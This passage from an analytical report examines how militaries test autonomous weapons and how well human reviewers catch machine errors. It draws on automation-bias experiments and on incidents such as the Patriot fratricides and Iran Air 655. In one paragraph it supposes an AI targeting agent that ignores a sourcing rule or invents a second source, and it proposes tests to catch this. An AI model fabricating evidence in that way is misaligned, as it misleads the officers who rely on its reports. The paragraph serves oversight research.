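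Many new weapons may get no oversight from the office. The letter cites the GAO's finding that by February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts in the "middle tier", a faster route for developing and buying weapons. The auditors also recorded concern that the services might use this route to avoid operational tests. The directive's testing rules apply whichever route a weapon takes, but they are weaker when nobody independent checks whether the tests were realistic.

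Senator Warren's office wrote that by 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of the test office's unclassified annual reports from its official website. The removal leaves the public with even less evidence of how well the military's recognition software works outside demonstrations, so a foreign buyer or a legislator may have to rely on the manufacturer.

### Combat experience and tests of language models

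The Pentagon also plans to rely on experience in the field. In October 2026, two officials in charge of its autonomous weapons initiative wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems it expands, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They promised not to declare systems ready on paper. Combat supplies real weather, tired crews and an enemy who adapts, which are hard to reproduce on a test range.

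Strike records are a poor way to measure false positives, because a unit can often tell that the drone hit a vehicle but not who was in it. If crews record every burned-out vehicle as a military one, their software will appear to make no mistakes. When many systems compete in a few trials, the winner probably owes some of its score to luck, so the buyer should test it again before relying on that score. If the first realistic test takes place in a populated area, the failures it reveals can harm civilians.

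Language models need different tests from image recognition systems. Liang reports that the Senate bill largely supports the Pentagon's efforts to expand its use of generative AI and AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Suppose an agent reads intelligence reports and proposes targets, and has been told to leave out any building that lacks a second source. Its detection rate will not show whether it followed that instruction or invented the second source. Testers have to give it tasks in which breaking the rule would produce a more impressive list, then check its list against the original reports. They should repeat these tests whenever a supplier replaces the model, even if the officer's screen looks the same.

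### Setting a threshold

As in the argument over delegation, a system should count as reliable enough only if it performs better than the best human alternative, such as an operator whose software gives warnings. The comparison should also count missed threats, because otherwise a system that never fires would score best.

Comparing a machine's error rate fairly with a human operator's takes a lot of testing. Suppose the operator attacks the wrong object in 4 out of 1,000 cases and the machine does so in 2. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, testers would need about 12,000 trials of each. A two-week exercise with 200 engagements therefore can't credibly show that the machine halves the number of mistakes. When there is this little evidence, whoever wants to remove the operator should bear the burden of proof.

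Whoever sets the threshold must also specify what it counts. In the 1960s, according to Weaver, it was often unclear whether a probability of accidental detonation applied to one weapon or all of them, and to one year or a weapon's lifetime. The vehicle-search system's performance can similarly be described in three ways: it wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles, two-thirds of its nominations are wrong, and each search produces 198 wrong nominations. A seller will prefer to quote the first. For a weapon that fires, the expected number of wrong attacks per month is usually the most informative measure, because it rises if the army uses the weapon more often.

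The threshold should also specify the conditions in which it applies. For example, a commander could require fewer than one wrong shot in 1,000 engagements over closed airspace, by day and night, in rain and fog, with the current software. The test should include enough trials in each kind of weather. If the system completed 2,900 trials in sunshine and 100 in fog without a failure, the results would support only the claim that its failure rate in fog is below about 3%. When conditions arise that the tests did not cover, the army should switch the weapon off unless it has new evidence that the system is reliable in them.

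The worst mistakes need their own limit, because an average error rate can hide them. If one gun wrongly shoots down ten unmanned survey drones in a year and another wrongly shoots down only one aircraft, an airliner with 200 people aboard, the second gun has the lower error rate. The nuclear criteria set a separate limit for the failure that matters most, and a commander can do the same by listing the few mistakes that would be intolerable even once.

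Testing alone will seldom show that a mistake such as attacking an airliner is rare enough. To show that its gun would attack an airliner in fewer than one in a million encounters, the air base would need three million trials without a mistake. The commander would do better to keep airliners out of range, fit a stop that prevents the gun from pointing at the approach path, and lock the gun when a separate receiver picks up an airliner's identification signal. Each safeguard needs its own test, followed by a search for anything that could defeat them all, such as a power cut or a wrong map. If the base cannot close its airspace and the other safeguards depend on the same map, the gun has not met the threshold, however well it performed in tests.

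## Working out what a human check adds

If the air base can't make its gun reliable enough to fire on its own, someone will probably suggest that a person approve each shot. Whether this helps depends on how many wrong shots the person stops and how many right ones the review delays or prevents.

In the vehicle-search example, the software nominated 293 vehicles, 198 of them civilian. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer stops. A reviewer with a 90% catch rate lets about 20 of the civilian vehicles through, while one with a 30% catch rate lets through about 139. An army could truthfully say that "an analyst approves every target" with either reviewer.

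A high catch rate does not by itself show that a reviewer has good judgement. A reviewer who rejects 90% of nominations at random will catch about 90% of the wrong ones, but will also reject about 90% of the right ones.

| Reviewer | Civilian vehicles approved | Military vehicles approved | Share of approvals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 198 | 95 | 32% |
| Catches 30%, wrongly rejects 5% | 139 | 90 | 39% |
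| Catches 90%, wrongly rejects 5% | 20 | 90 | 82% |
| Rejects 90% at random | 20 | 10 | 32% |

An analyst who spends 20 seconds reviewing each nomination can take a second look at the picture and finish the list in about 98 minutes. At ten minutes each, the analyst may be able to watch earlier video, find the vehicle on another sensor or call a nearby unit, but the list takes about 49 hours, or six eight-hour shifts. If the software produces a new list of this length every day and the army assigns one analyst to it for eight hours, each vehicle gets about 98 seconds.

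### Why reviewers tend to repeat the machine's mistakes

A reviewer who sees only the machine's evidence will often make the same mistakes. If the software mistakes a farmer's lorry with a long pipe on the back for a rocket launcher, an analyst looking at the same blurry picture may do so too, especially if the lorry has a box around it labelled "launcher".

This makes it easy to overestimate a reviewer. Suppose an analyst, tested on all 9,900 civilian vehicles, misidentifies only 297 of them, or 3%. If the analyst's errors were unrelated to the software's, the analyst would miss only about 6 of the 198 wrong nominations. But the software has already screened out the 9,702 civilian vehicles that were easier for it to classify, and those left on the list are disproportionately ones that look military. If 100 of the analyst's 297 errors are among them, the analyst catches about 50% of the wrong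 nominations, rather than the 97% that the test result implies.

People and software make some different mistakes. A badly trained system might mistake a van for a tank because the van is standing in snow, which an analyst would not do. A human check therefore adds most when the system's errors look absurd to a person. It adds little when the picture is misleading or when the analyst and the system rely on the same outdated record of who owns the vehicle. It also can't catch the five military vehicles that the software missed, because they are not on the list the analyst checks.

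The problem is worse if the software is an AI agent that gathers and summarises reports. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch such systems' errors by reviewing only their output. An officer cannot tell from a well-written summary which reports the agent left out.

### When approval does more good than harm

A reviewer prevents some wrong attacks, but also loses some right ones, either by rejecting them or by taking too long. A simple rule compares the two effects. It needs five quantities:

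- *q* is the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong.
- *c* is the catch rate.
- *W* is the harm done by a wrong attack.
- *m* is the chance that the review loses a right attack.
- *L* is the harm done by losing it.

For each recommendation, human approval prevents an average harm of *q* × *c* × *W* and causes an average harm of (1 − *q*) × *m* × *L*. It helps when it prevents more harm on average than it causes.

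Suppose 1% of recommendations are wrong, the reviewer catches half of them, and the review loses 5% of the right ones. Suppose also that a wrong attack is ten times as bad as losing a right one, so *W* is 200 and *L* is 20 (only the ratio matters). Approval then prevents 0.01 × 0.5 × 200 = 1.00 units of harm and causes 0.99 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.99. Because the two are almost equal, small changes in the rates determine whether approval helps. It does more harm than good if the catch rate is 30%, but is clearly worthwhile if the review loses only 2% of right attacks.

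In the vehicle search, two-thirds of the nominations are wrong, so even the reviewer who catches 30% of the errors is worth having unless losing a right target is more than 12 times as bad as hitting a wrong one. But the rule only compares attacking with approval to attacking without it. With that reviewer, the army would still hit 139 civilian vehicles, so it should not use the list for attacks at all.

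A human check can do much more harm than good when a gun crew has only a few seconds to fire. In the first example, if waiting for approval makes half of the right shots too late, the harm from lost shots rises from 0.99 to 9.9, while the benefit stays at 1.00.

Few studies measure both *c* and *m*. *EduPanel* (2026) did so for experts who checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. With those values, and with a wrong attack again ten times as bad as a lost one, human approval would be worthwhile if more than about 2.2% of recommendations were wrong. Target analysts may not perform like people who judge teaching, but an army could run the same kind of test.

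The rule treats all wrong attacks as equally bad, but a reviewer might stop many minor mistakes and miss the one that kills 50 people. Setting the ratio of *W* to *L* is a moral judgement that someone has to defend. The rule also does not determine who is accountable for the attack, and a favourable result does not excuse an attacker from the legal duty to take feasible precautions.

It also treats *c* and *m* as fixed, although both depend on how people respond to the machine. Automation bias lowers the catch rate, and algorithm aversion makes people reject more good recommendations.

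### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a military setting, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden.

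In most rounds, participants gave an answer and then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer, and did so 23% of the time.

This figure is more useful for comparing groups than for measuring how often advice misled people, because a change could also correct a mistake. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among those with a little more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI trust it too much because they don't yet know its limits. If so, a short introductory course could make reviewers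 worse. But the study compared different people and did not train anyone.

More skilled participants also changed their answers less often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right did so 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

### Are cadets harder to mislead?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers in 14% of rounds with advice, and the civilians in 23%.

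Whether the cadets were right to change their answers less often depends on whether the advice was good or bad. Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves. Across all of these rounds, including those in which the AI's advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. For only the rounds with wrong advice, the rates estimated with the study's statistical model were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

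Even these figures probably understate the danger. There were only two possible answers, so people who first answered incorrectly already agreed with the wrong advice, and it could mislead only those who had first answered correctly. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and civilians 52%. If they did equally well in the test rounds, which were easier, wrong advice misled about 11% of the cadets and about 35% of the civilians who had first answered correctly.

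The cadets may have resisted bad advice because they were better at the task. A civilian who scores 52% on a question with two answers is close to guessing, and has little reason to prefer a guess to advice from a tested system. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the gap between the groups remained, which is some evidence that skill isn't the whole explanation. But the adjustment can't remove all of the difference in skill, because the scores come from only five rounds, and someone who guesses will get at least four of five right about 19% of the time.

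The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, while the cadets took it in 2025, knew more about AI and had volunteered from a class of 529. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference.

In one respect, the cadets' caution could mislead them. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to the civilians. The "tested" adviser in this experiment was wrong just as often, so the label made the cadets more willing to accept advice that was no more reliable. Paying attention to testing is sensible, so an army should make sure a system is well tested before telling its officers that it is.

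The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds and civilians in 45.1%. These figures probably do not measure algorithm aversion. If they did, cadets would have rejected correct advice about nine times in ten, because the advice was right in only about half of those rounds. The number of rounds suggests that the count includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that researchers should leave such cases out because nobody can tell whether a person relied on advice that matched their first answer.

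The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how often officers would reject good recommendations, but the danger is real. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the American warship Vincennes, who overrode a correct identification before shooting down an airliner in 1988.

### Simulated decisions to kill

People deferred much more in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight aerial pictures in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

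When the robot disagreed with them, the 135 students in the first experiment changed their identification 58% of the time, and the 423 online participants in the second did so 67% of the time. Across these disagreements, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. A humanlike appearance made little difference, since online participants changed their identification 65% of the time when the disagreement came from a plain machine that showed its answers in a text box.

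The participants' trust in the robot was partly reasonable, because they were unsure of their own memory and thought the robot was better at the task. Someone who is right 72% of the time should usually accept advice from a system that is right 90% of the time. But this robot was guessing, and the participants received no feedback that could have corrected their mistake. Analysts who never learn who was in a vehicle similarly lack feedback.

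The numbers don't carry over to real targeting, which Holbrook and colleagues say their task was not meant to model. Participants could not look at the marked picture again or consult anything else, whereas an analyst usually can. It is mildly reassuring that people were less willing to reverse an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy".

Advice can also affect judgements about how many civilian deaths to accept. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 cadets changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

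The robot and the human were almost equally persuasive, at 49% and 48%, which suggests that the cadets were responding to advice in general rather than deferring to machines in particular. The question had no correct answer, so the study cannot show that their answers got worse. But the result is a reason to worry about software that presents a proportionality assessment along with a target, because the officer's view may depend on which consideration the screen showed last.

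### Professionals at their own work

Students and online volunteers may care less about getting the answer right than people doing their real jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found support for this. Nine of the studies it collected reported automation bias and four did not. The bias was weak or absent when experts did a task from their own work. Many of the studies that found it used online workers with no stake in the answer and little knowledge of the subject.

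Even experts can be misled by wrong AI suggestions, though experience helps a great deal. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20%. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82% to 46%.

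Oversight worked better in a trial with heart specialists. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of an AI system's answers. When they oversaw the system, they usually spotted these fabrications, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall. The 6.5% excludes any fabrications they missed, but they could check the answers against evidence such as scans. In one case, the system described a feature of the heart that the scan had not explicitly shown.

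*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to a machine when its answer is harder to check independently, and the two medical results fit that pattern. A cardiologist can compare a statement with the patient's records in a minute, but a radiologist who disagrees with a suggested rating can only look at the same image again. An analyst with one blurry picture of a lorry has the same problem.

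### Why rare errors get through

As software improves, its reviewers have fewer mistakes to find, and people are bad at finding rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched pictures for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

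People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. It is one of the main difficulties in vigilance, or staying alert for rare events. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern as novices. People miss more mainly because they become readier to conclude that nothing is there, not because they lose the ability to see the target, so they usually raise fewer false alarms too.

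A reviewer looking for wrong nominations is doing a similar but not identical task. If the figures carry over, a reviewer checking 1,000 recommendations from a system that is wrong half the time would catch 465 of the 500 errors and miss 35. If the system were wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer would catch 7 of the 10 errors and miss 3. The more accurate system would still be much safer overall, but the reviewer would add far less to it and catch a smaller share of its errors.

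A test in which half the recommendations are wrong will make reviewers look better than they will be in service. Caruso and colleagues point out that laboratory studies typically put targets in 50% of pictures. The aircraft experiments also gave wrong advice about half the time. Their participants might have done worse when checking a system that had been right 200 times in a row.

### What the experiments cannot show about combat

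None of these participants was in danger. In combat, a reviewer may be exhausted, with a commander waiting for an answer and friends under fire. They might approve a doubtful target for fear that rejecting it would get their own soldiers killed. But knowing that real people will die could also make them check more carefully. We cannot determine from surveys and simulations which effect is stronger.

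Researchers disagree about whether time pressure increases automation bias, even though time pressure is easy to create in a laboratory. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of this bias among people who examine tissue samples, describes the earlier evidence as inconclusive and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. A short deadline limits what a reviewer can check, whether or not it also makes them trust the system more.

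Most of the experiments also test individuals who use a system only briefly. A targeting staff uses the same software for months and may learn its typical mistakes, or may stop looking for them. Staff also have to follow orders, and Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures could require them to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Choosing less gullible analysts would not prevent the resulting mistakes, because they would come from the organisation. The enemy will also be looking for disguises that fool both the software and the staff.

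Similar gaps exist outside the military. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of performance, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real settings.

Combat records rarely show whether an analyst was right to reject a nomination, because nobody attacks the vehicle and there is usually no later inspection. An army can get better evidence from exercises in which its own crews check real sensor recordings and it already knows what every vehicle was. The crews should have their normal workload, and the recordings should come with a realistic share of errors. Even then, the exercise won't test how the crews perform under fire.

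### Judging before seeing the advice

One way to reduce automation bias is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* describes similar findings in medical imaging, where computer marks on a scan did more harm when they were visible from the start than when they appeared after the reader's first decision.

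Having analysts answer before they see the software's answer is not enough on its own. Holbrook's participants and the cadets all answered first, and many still switched to the machine's answer when it differed from theirs. The main benefit of answering first may be that it reveals the disagreement. The army could then send each disputed vehicle to a second analyst who does not know which answer came from the software, instead of asking the first analyst to reconsider.

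The first judgement must also be independent in practice. If the analyst's queue contains only vehicles the software has flagged, the analyst knows the advice before looking. Mixing in vehicles the software did not flag would fix this and reveal some of the military vehicles it missed, but the analyst would have more pictures to review.

Making people wait is less promising. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier attempts to reduce people's tendency to miss rare targets. Delaying the response did not eliminate this tendency, and neither did showing people which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at. Having two people search had mixed results. A compulsory ten-second pause before an operator can press "approve" may therefore do little to improve the check.

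### Evidence the machine did not use

A second source of evidence addresses the problem of shared errors. Suppose the analyst who catches 30% of the wrong nominations can also ask a ground observer, who recognises 80% of the civilian vehicles that remain. The number that get through falls from 139 to about 28. This works only if the observer has seen the vehicle and is not repeating what headquarters got from the software.

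Explanations from the software do not reliably improve a human check. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. An explanation such as "long tube on vehicle bed" draws the analyst's attention to the same feature that caused the software's error, whereas "this vehicle left the depot at 06:10, see video" gives the analyst evidence to check.

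A clearer display may not make human checks more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a new screen that showed people reviewing an AI agent's work the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. Buyers should therefore be wary if a manufacturer's evidence for a new interface is that officers like it.

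How well a human check works also depends on how much effort it takes to disagree with the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI system's errors if doing so took extra work. If approving a target takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form, reviewers will approve some wrong targets because of the form.

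### Planting errors on purpose

Airports in many countries insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, then tell the screener at once that it was a test. Becker and colleagues examined whether such tests help people find real targets by having students search for rare letters among similar ones. In some blocks, the researchers added pictures that always contained a target and showed students where it was after they answered. In one experiment, this raised the share of real targets that students found from 68% to 76% without increasing false alarms.

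The benefit depended on the choice of planted targets. When students looked for two letters but only one appeared in the extra pictures, they got no better at finding the other. Targeting staff who practise on planted school buses may therefore get no better at noticing farm lorries. The planted cases need to cover the mistakes the software makes, and someone has to update them as those mistakes change.

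The army can also measure the catch rate with planted errors. If analysts stop 30 of 50, the estimate is 60%, with a plausible range from about 46% to 74%. The estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. The army must make sure no weapon can act on a planted nomination that an analyst approves.

### Training and practice

People who have had general training in AI can still be misled by its errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that one group received error-free suggestions and the other received some with serious planted errors. The second group scored significantly lower, 73.3% against 84.9%, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so it cannot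 show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

Skill at the task itself seems to protect people more, judging by the experienced radiologists and the people who did well in the aircraft practice rounds. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found much less automation bias at the higher of two training levels, although it involved only about 20 radiology residents. Analysts would therefore spend more of their training learning to recognise vehicles in poor pictures and less on lectures about how AI works.

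Relying on software may weaken that skill. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths that can become cancerous. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found such a growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so a change in patients or effort could explain some of the fall.

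Gan and Gan also use a mathematical model to show why better software can leave an organisation with weaker human reviewers. While an excellent automated checker works, human skill adds little, so the organisation has less reason to pay for practice. In their illustration, an organisation with the best checker finds 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails. An organisation with a less informative checker finds 86.8% while it works and 75% when it first fails. These numbers come from the model's assumptions, but armies have the same incentive to cut practice.

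Some regulators require practice for this reason. Gan and Gan give the example of American nuclear reactor operators, who keep their active status only if they work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. A targeting staff could review some recordings each month with the software switched off. If its unaided catch rate falls, the army should assign fewer nominations to each analyst or stop using the list for attacks until the analysts have had more practice.

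## Overseeing weapons that must fire within seconds

Targeting staff who doubt a proposed target can usually wait for another image, but an air-defence crew that waits too long may lose the ship or base it is defending. A person's contribution to an air-defence decision depends on how many seconds remain to make it. A reviewer can estimate that time with simple arithmetic.

### How many seconds the crew has

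If a ship's radar is 20 metres above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres, the curve of the earth hides the missile until it is about 28 km away. If the radar first detects it at 25 km, the missile reaches the ship in about 83 seconds at 300 metres per second, slightly slower than sound, or in about 28 seconds at 900 metres per second.

The crew gets only part of this time. Suppose the system needs 10 seconds to establish a reliable track, the ship has to hit the missile at least 5 km away, and its interceptor takes 5 seconds to fly that far. The crew then has 15 seconds less to decide than the missile takes to reach the 5 km line.

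| Missile first seen at | Missile's speed | Time to impact | Time left for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 300 m/s | 83 seconds | 52 seconds |
| 25 km | 900 m/s | 28 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 100 km | 300 m/s | 333 seconds | 302 seconds |
| 100 km | 900 m/s | 111 seconds | 91 seconds |

In 52 seconds, a practised crew can call another ship. In 7 seconds, they can do little more than react to the screen.

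A slow decision can also leave the ship no time for a second shot. If the crew wants 3 seconds to see whether the first interceptor missed and then time to launch another, they must decide on the first shot at the slower missile within about 41 seconds. Against the faster missile, the ship has no time for a second shot even if it fires as soon as it has a track, so it would have to launch two interceptors together.

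A radar aircraft that spots the faster missile at 100 km gives the crew a minute and a half to respond. A commander who wants more human judgement in air defence may therefore gain more by placing sensors farther out than by improving the crew's displays.

### Why crews can switch to automatic

The Phalanx gun opens fire only when a missile is within about 1.5 km, a distance that a slower missile, flying at about 300 m/s, covers in 5 seconds. Nobody can examine a target in that time, so the crew's main decision is when to switch the gun to automatic and when to switch it off.

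Aegis, which links an American warship's radar, computers and missiles, works at longer ranges. By 1988 it could automate everything from tracking to the firing sequence (Ding, 2024, *Machine Failing*). *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist who had studied the US Army's Patriot missile batteries for more than 35 years, describes their two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it.

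The automatic mode exists partly because missiles are fast and partly because many can arrive at once. If a dozen arrive together, a crew that examines each one will be too slow to stop the last few. Hawley criticizes how the Army used automation, but he accepts that defending against a mass ballistic missile attack requires it.

When a crew has only a few seconds, the main difference between requiring human approval and allowing a human veto is whether the weapon fires if the crew does nothing. Failing to fire can be disastrous. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran. A timing error in the software had grown during long continuous operation, so the system could no longer track incoming missiles precisely. Ding writes that specialists knew of the fault and had a fix, but did not expect crews to run the computer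 for so long without restarting it.

The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system meant to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft would have been in the way. The Patriot works lower down, among ordinary air traffic, and the Army's original guidance was not to use the automatic mode. Hawley writes that after crews used it against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army came to trust it too much, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

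### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado bomber returning from Iraq and killed both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew of the battery were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. Their equipment sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew, who had about one minute to decide, fired.

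The crew followed the rules for self-defence, but the inquiry found fault with those rules. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered types from around the world, and the Tornado matched that description as it began to descend. A description based on the weapons Iraq had would have been narrower. The crew had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

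The Tornado's encrypted identification reply had failed, probably because of a power fault that triggered no cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler identification code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked a wider picture of the airspace, and the inquiry thought the limited communications might also explain why the code had not been loaded.

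US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributing factors, five of them about the Patriot battery. The British list is more useful to a reviewer because transponders will fail again, and a battery has to be safe when they do.

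The crew approved the shot, but they had only a minute to decide and had learned to fire within that time. Their only evidence was the machine's classification and an unanswered query.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had Patriot batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

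On 2 April, near Karbala in Iraq, a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, and a second battery reported it too. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that the matching reports made operators at both batteries and the command centre increasingly confident. But Ding explains that Patriot radars close together that followed the same aircraft could create false missile tracks, which crews called ghost tracks. If that happened here, the second report was not independent evidence, because the two radars had produced the error together.

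Central Command's summary says that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, but Hawley writes that the officer in charge there only said to bring the launchers to ready. The officer either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18. The missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

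If Hawley is right, the step meant to give people a second look caused the weapon to fire. A reviewer can check for this problem by separately asking everyone in the chain of command what the weapon will do after each order. If their answers differ, the crew can't reliably stop the weapon from firing.

### What changed after 2003

The Air Force then barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the rule, as Hawley puts it, in effect took the Patriot out of the fight. The rule did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

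The Army later added checks on decisions to fire and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen their training much, and it still moved them to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley wrote in 2017 that crews still made the same kinds of mistakes when tests departed from the script.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, called the Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Batteries fired at all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and hit at least eight. But two of their 11 targets were friendly aircraft, both of which they shot down.

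The panel's figures help explain how both could happen. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past about 60 batteries, so the batteries had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Two mistakes in two million chances would be an error rate of one in a million. Even that low rate was too high when there were over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

The panel wanted operators to have more control and returning aircraft to have safe corridors. The corridors are probably more dependable. Hawley doubts that anyone can stay alert for the rare moment when the system is wrong, and he quotes an Army general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

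### Iran Air 655

Unlike the Patriot crews, who relied on incorrect output from a machine, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes drew the wrong conclusion from largely correct data. On 3 July 1988, they shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. Captain William Rogers turned the firing key himself, so no automatic mode was responsible.

Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats when Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighters also used. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) analysed the ship's recordings, which show that the airliner climbed steadily, stayed inside its air corridor and sent a civilian code throughout. But the crew told Rogers that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship.

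Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. It supplied an aircraft's height, speed, position and code, and people had to work out what these meant. The investigation therefore does not support Kahn and colleagues' account that the crew overrode a correct identification.

The mistaken label came from an operator who briefly picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had set the receiver to the airfield's distance and did not adjust it as the airliner flew away. A sailor then looked for the flight in the published schedule but missed it. Cox blames this on the dark control room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure (*The Fog of War*, 2018).

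It is less clear why the crew thought the aircraft was descending. The large screens in front of the captain could not show its altitude. Smaller console displays could show the altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings from different moments. According to Ding, an Aegis engineer with combat experience had argued for such an indicator years earlier and lost.

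The investigators, like Arkin, suspected that the crew, under stress, saw what they expected to see. Cox gives another explanation, which is that Aegis had changed the airliner's track number, so when Rogers asked about the old number, he got a correct answer about an American jet descending elsewhere. Ding treats this as possible but unproven. If it is true, the crew misread the situation partly because the software changed a label without alerting them.

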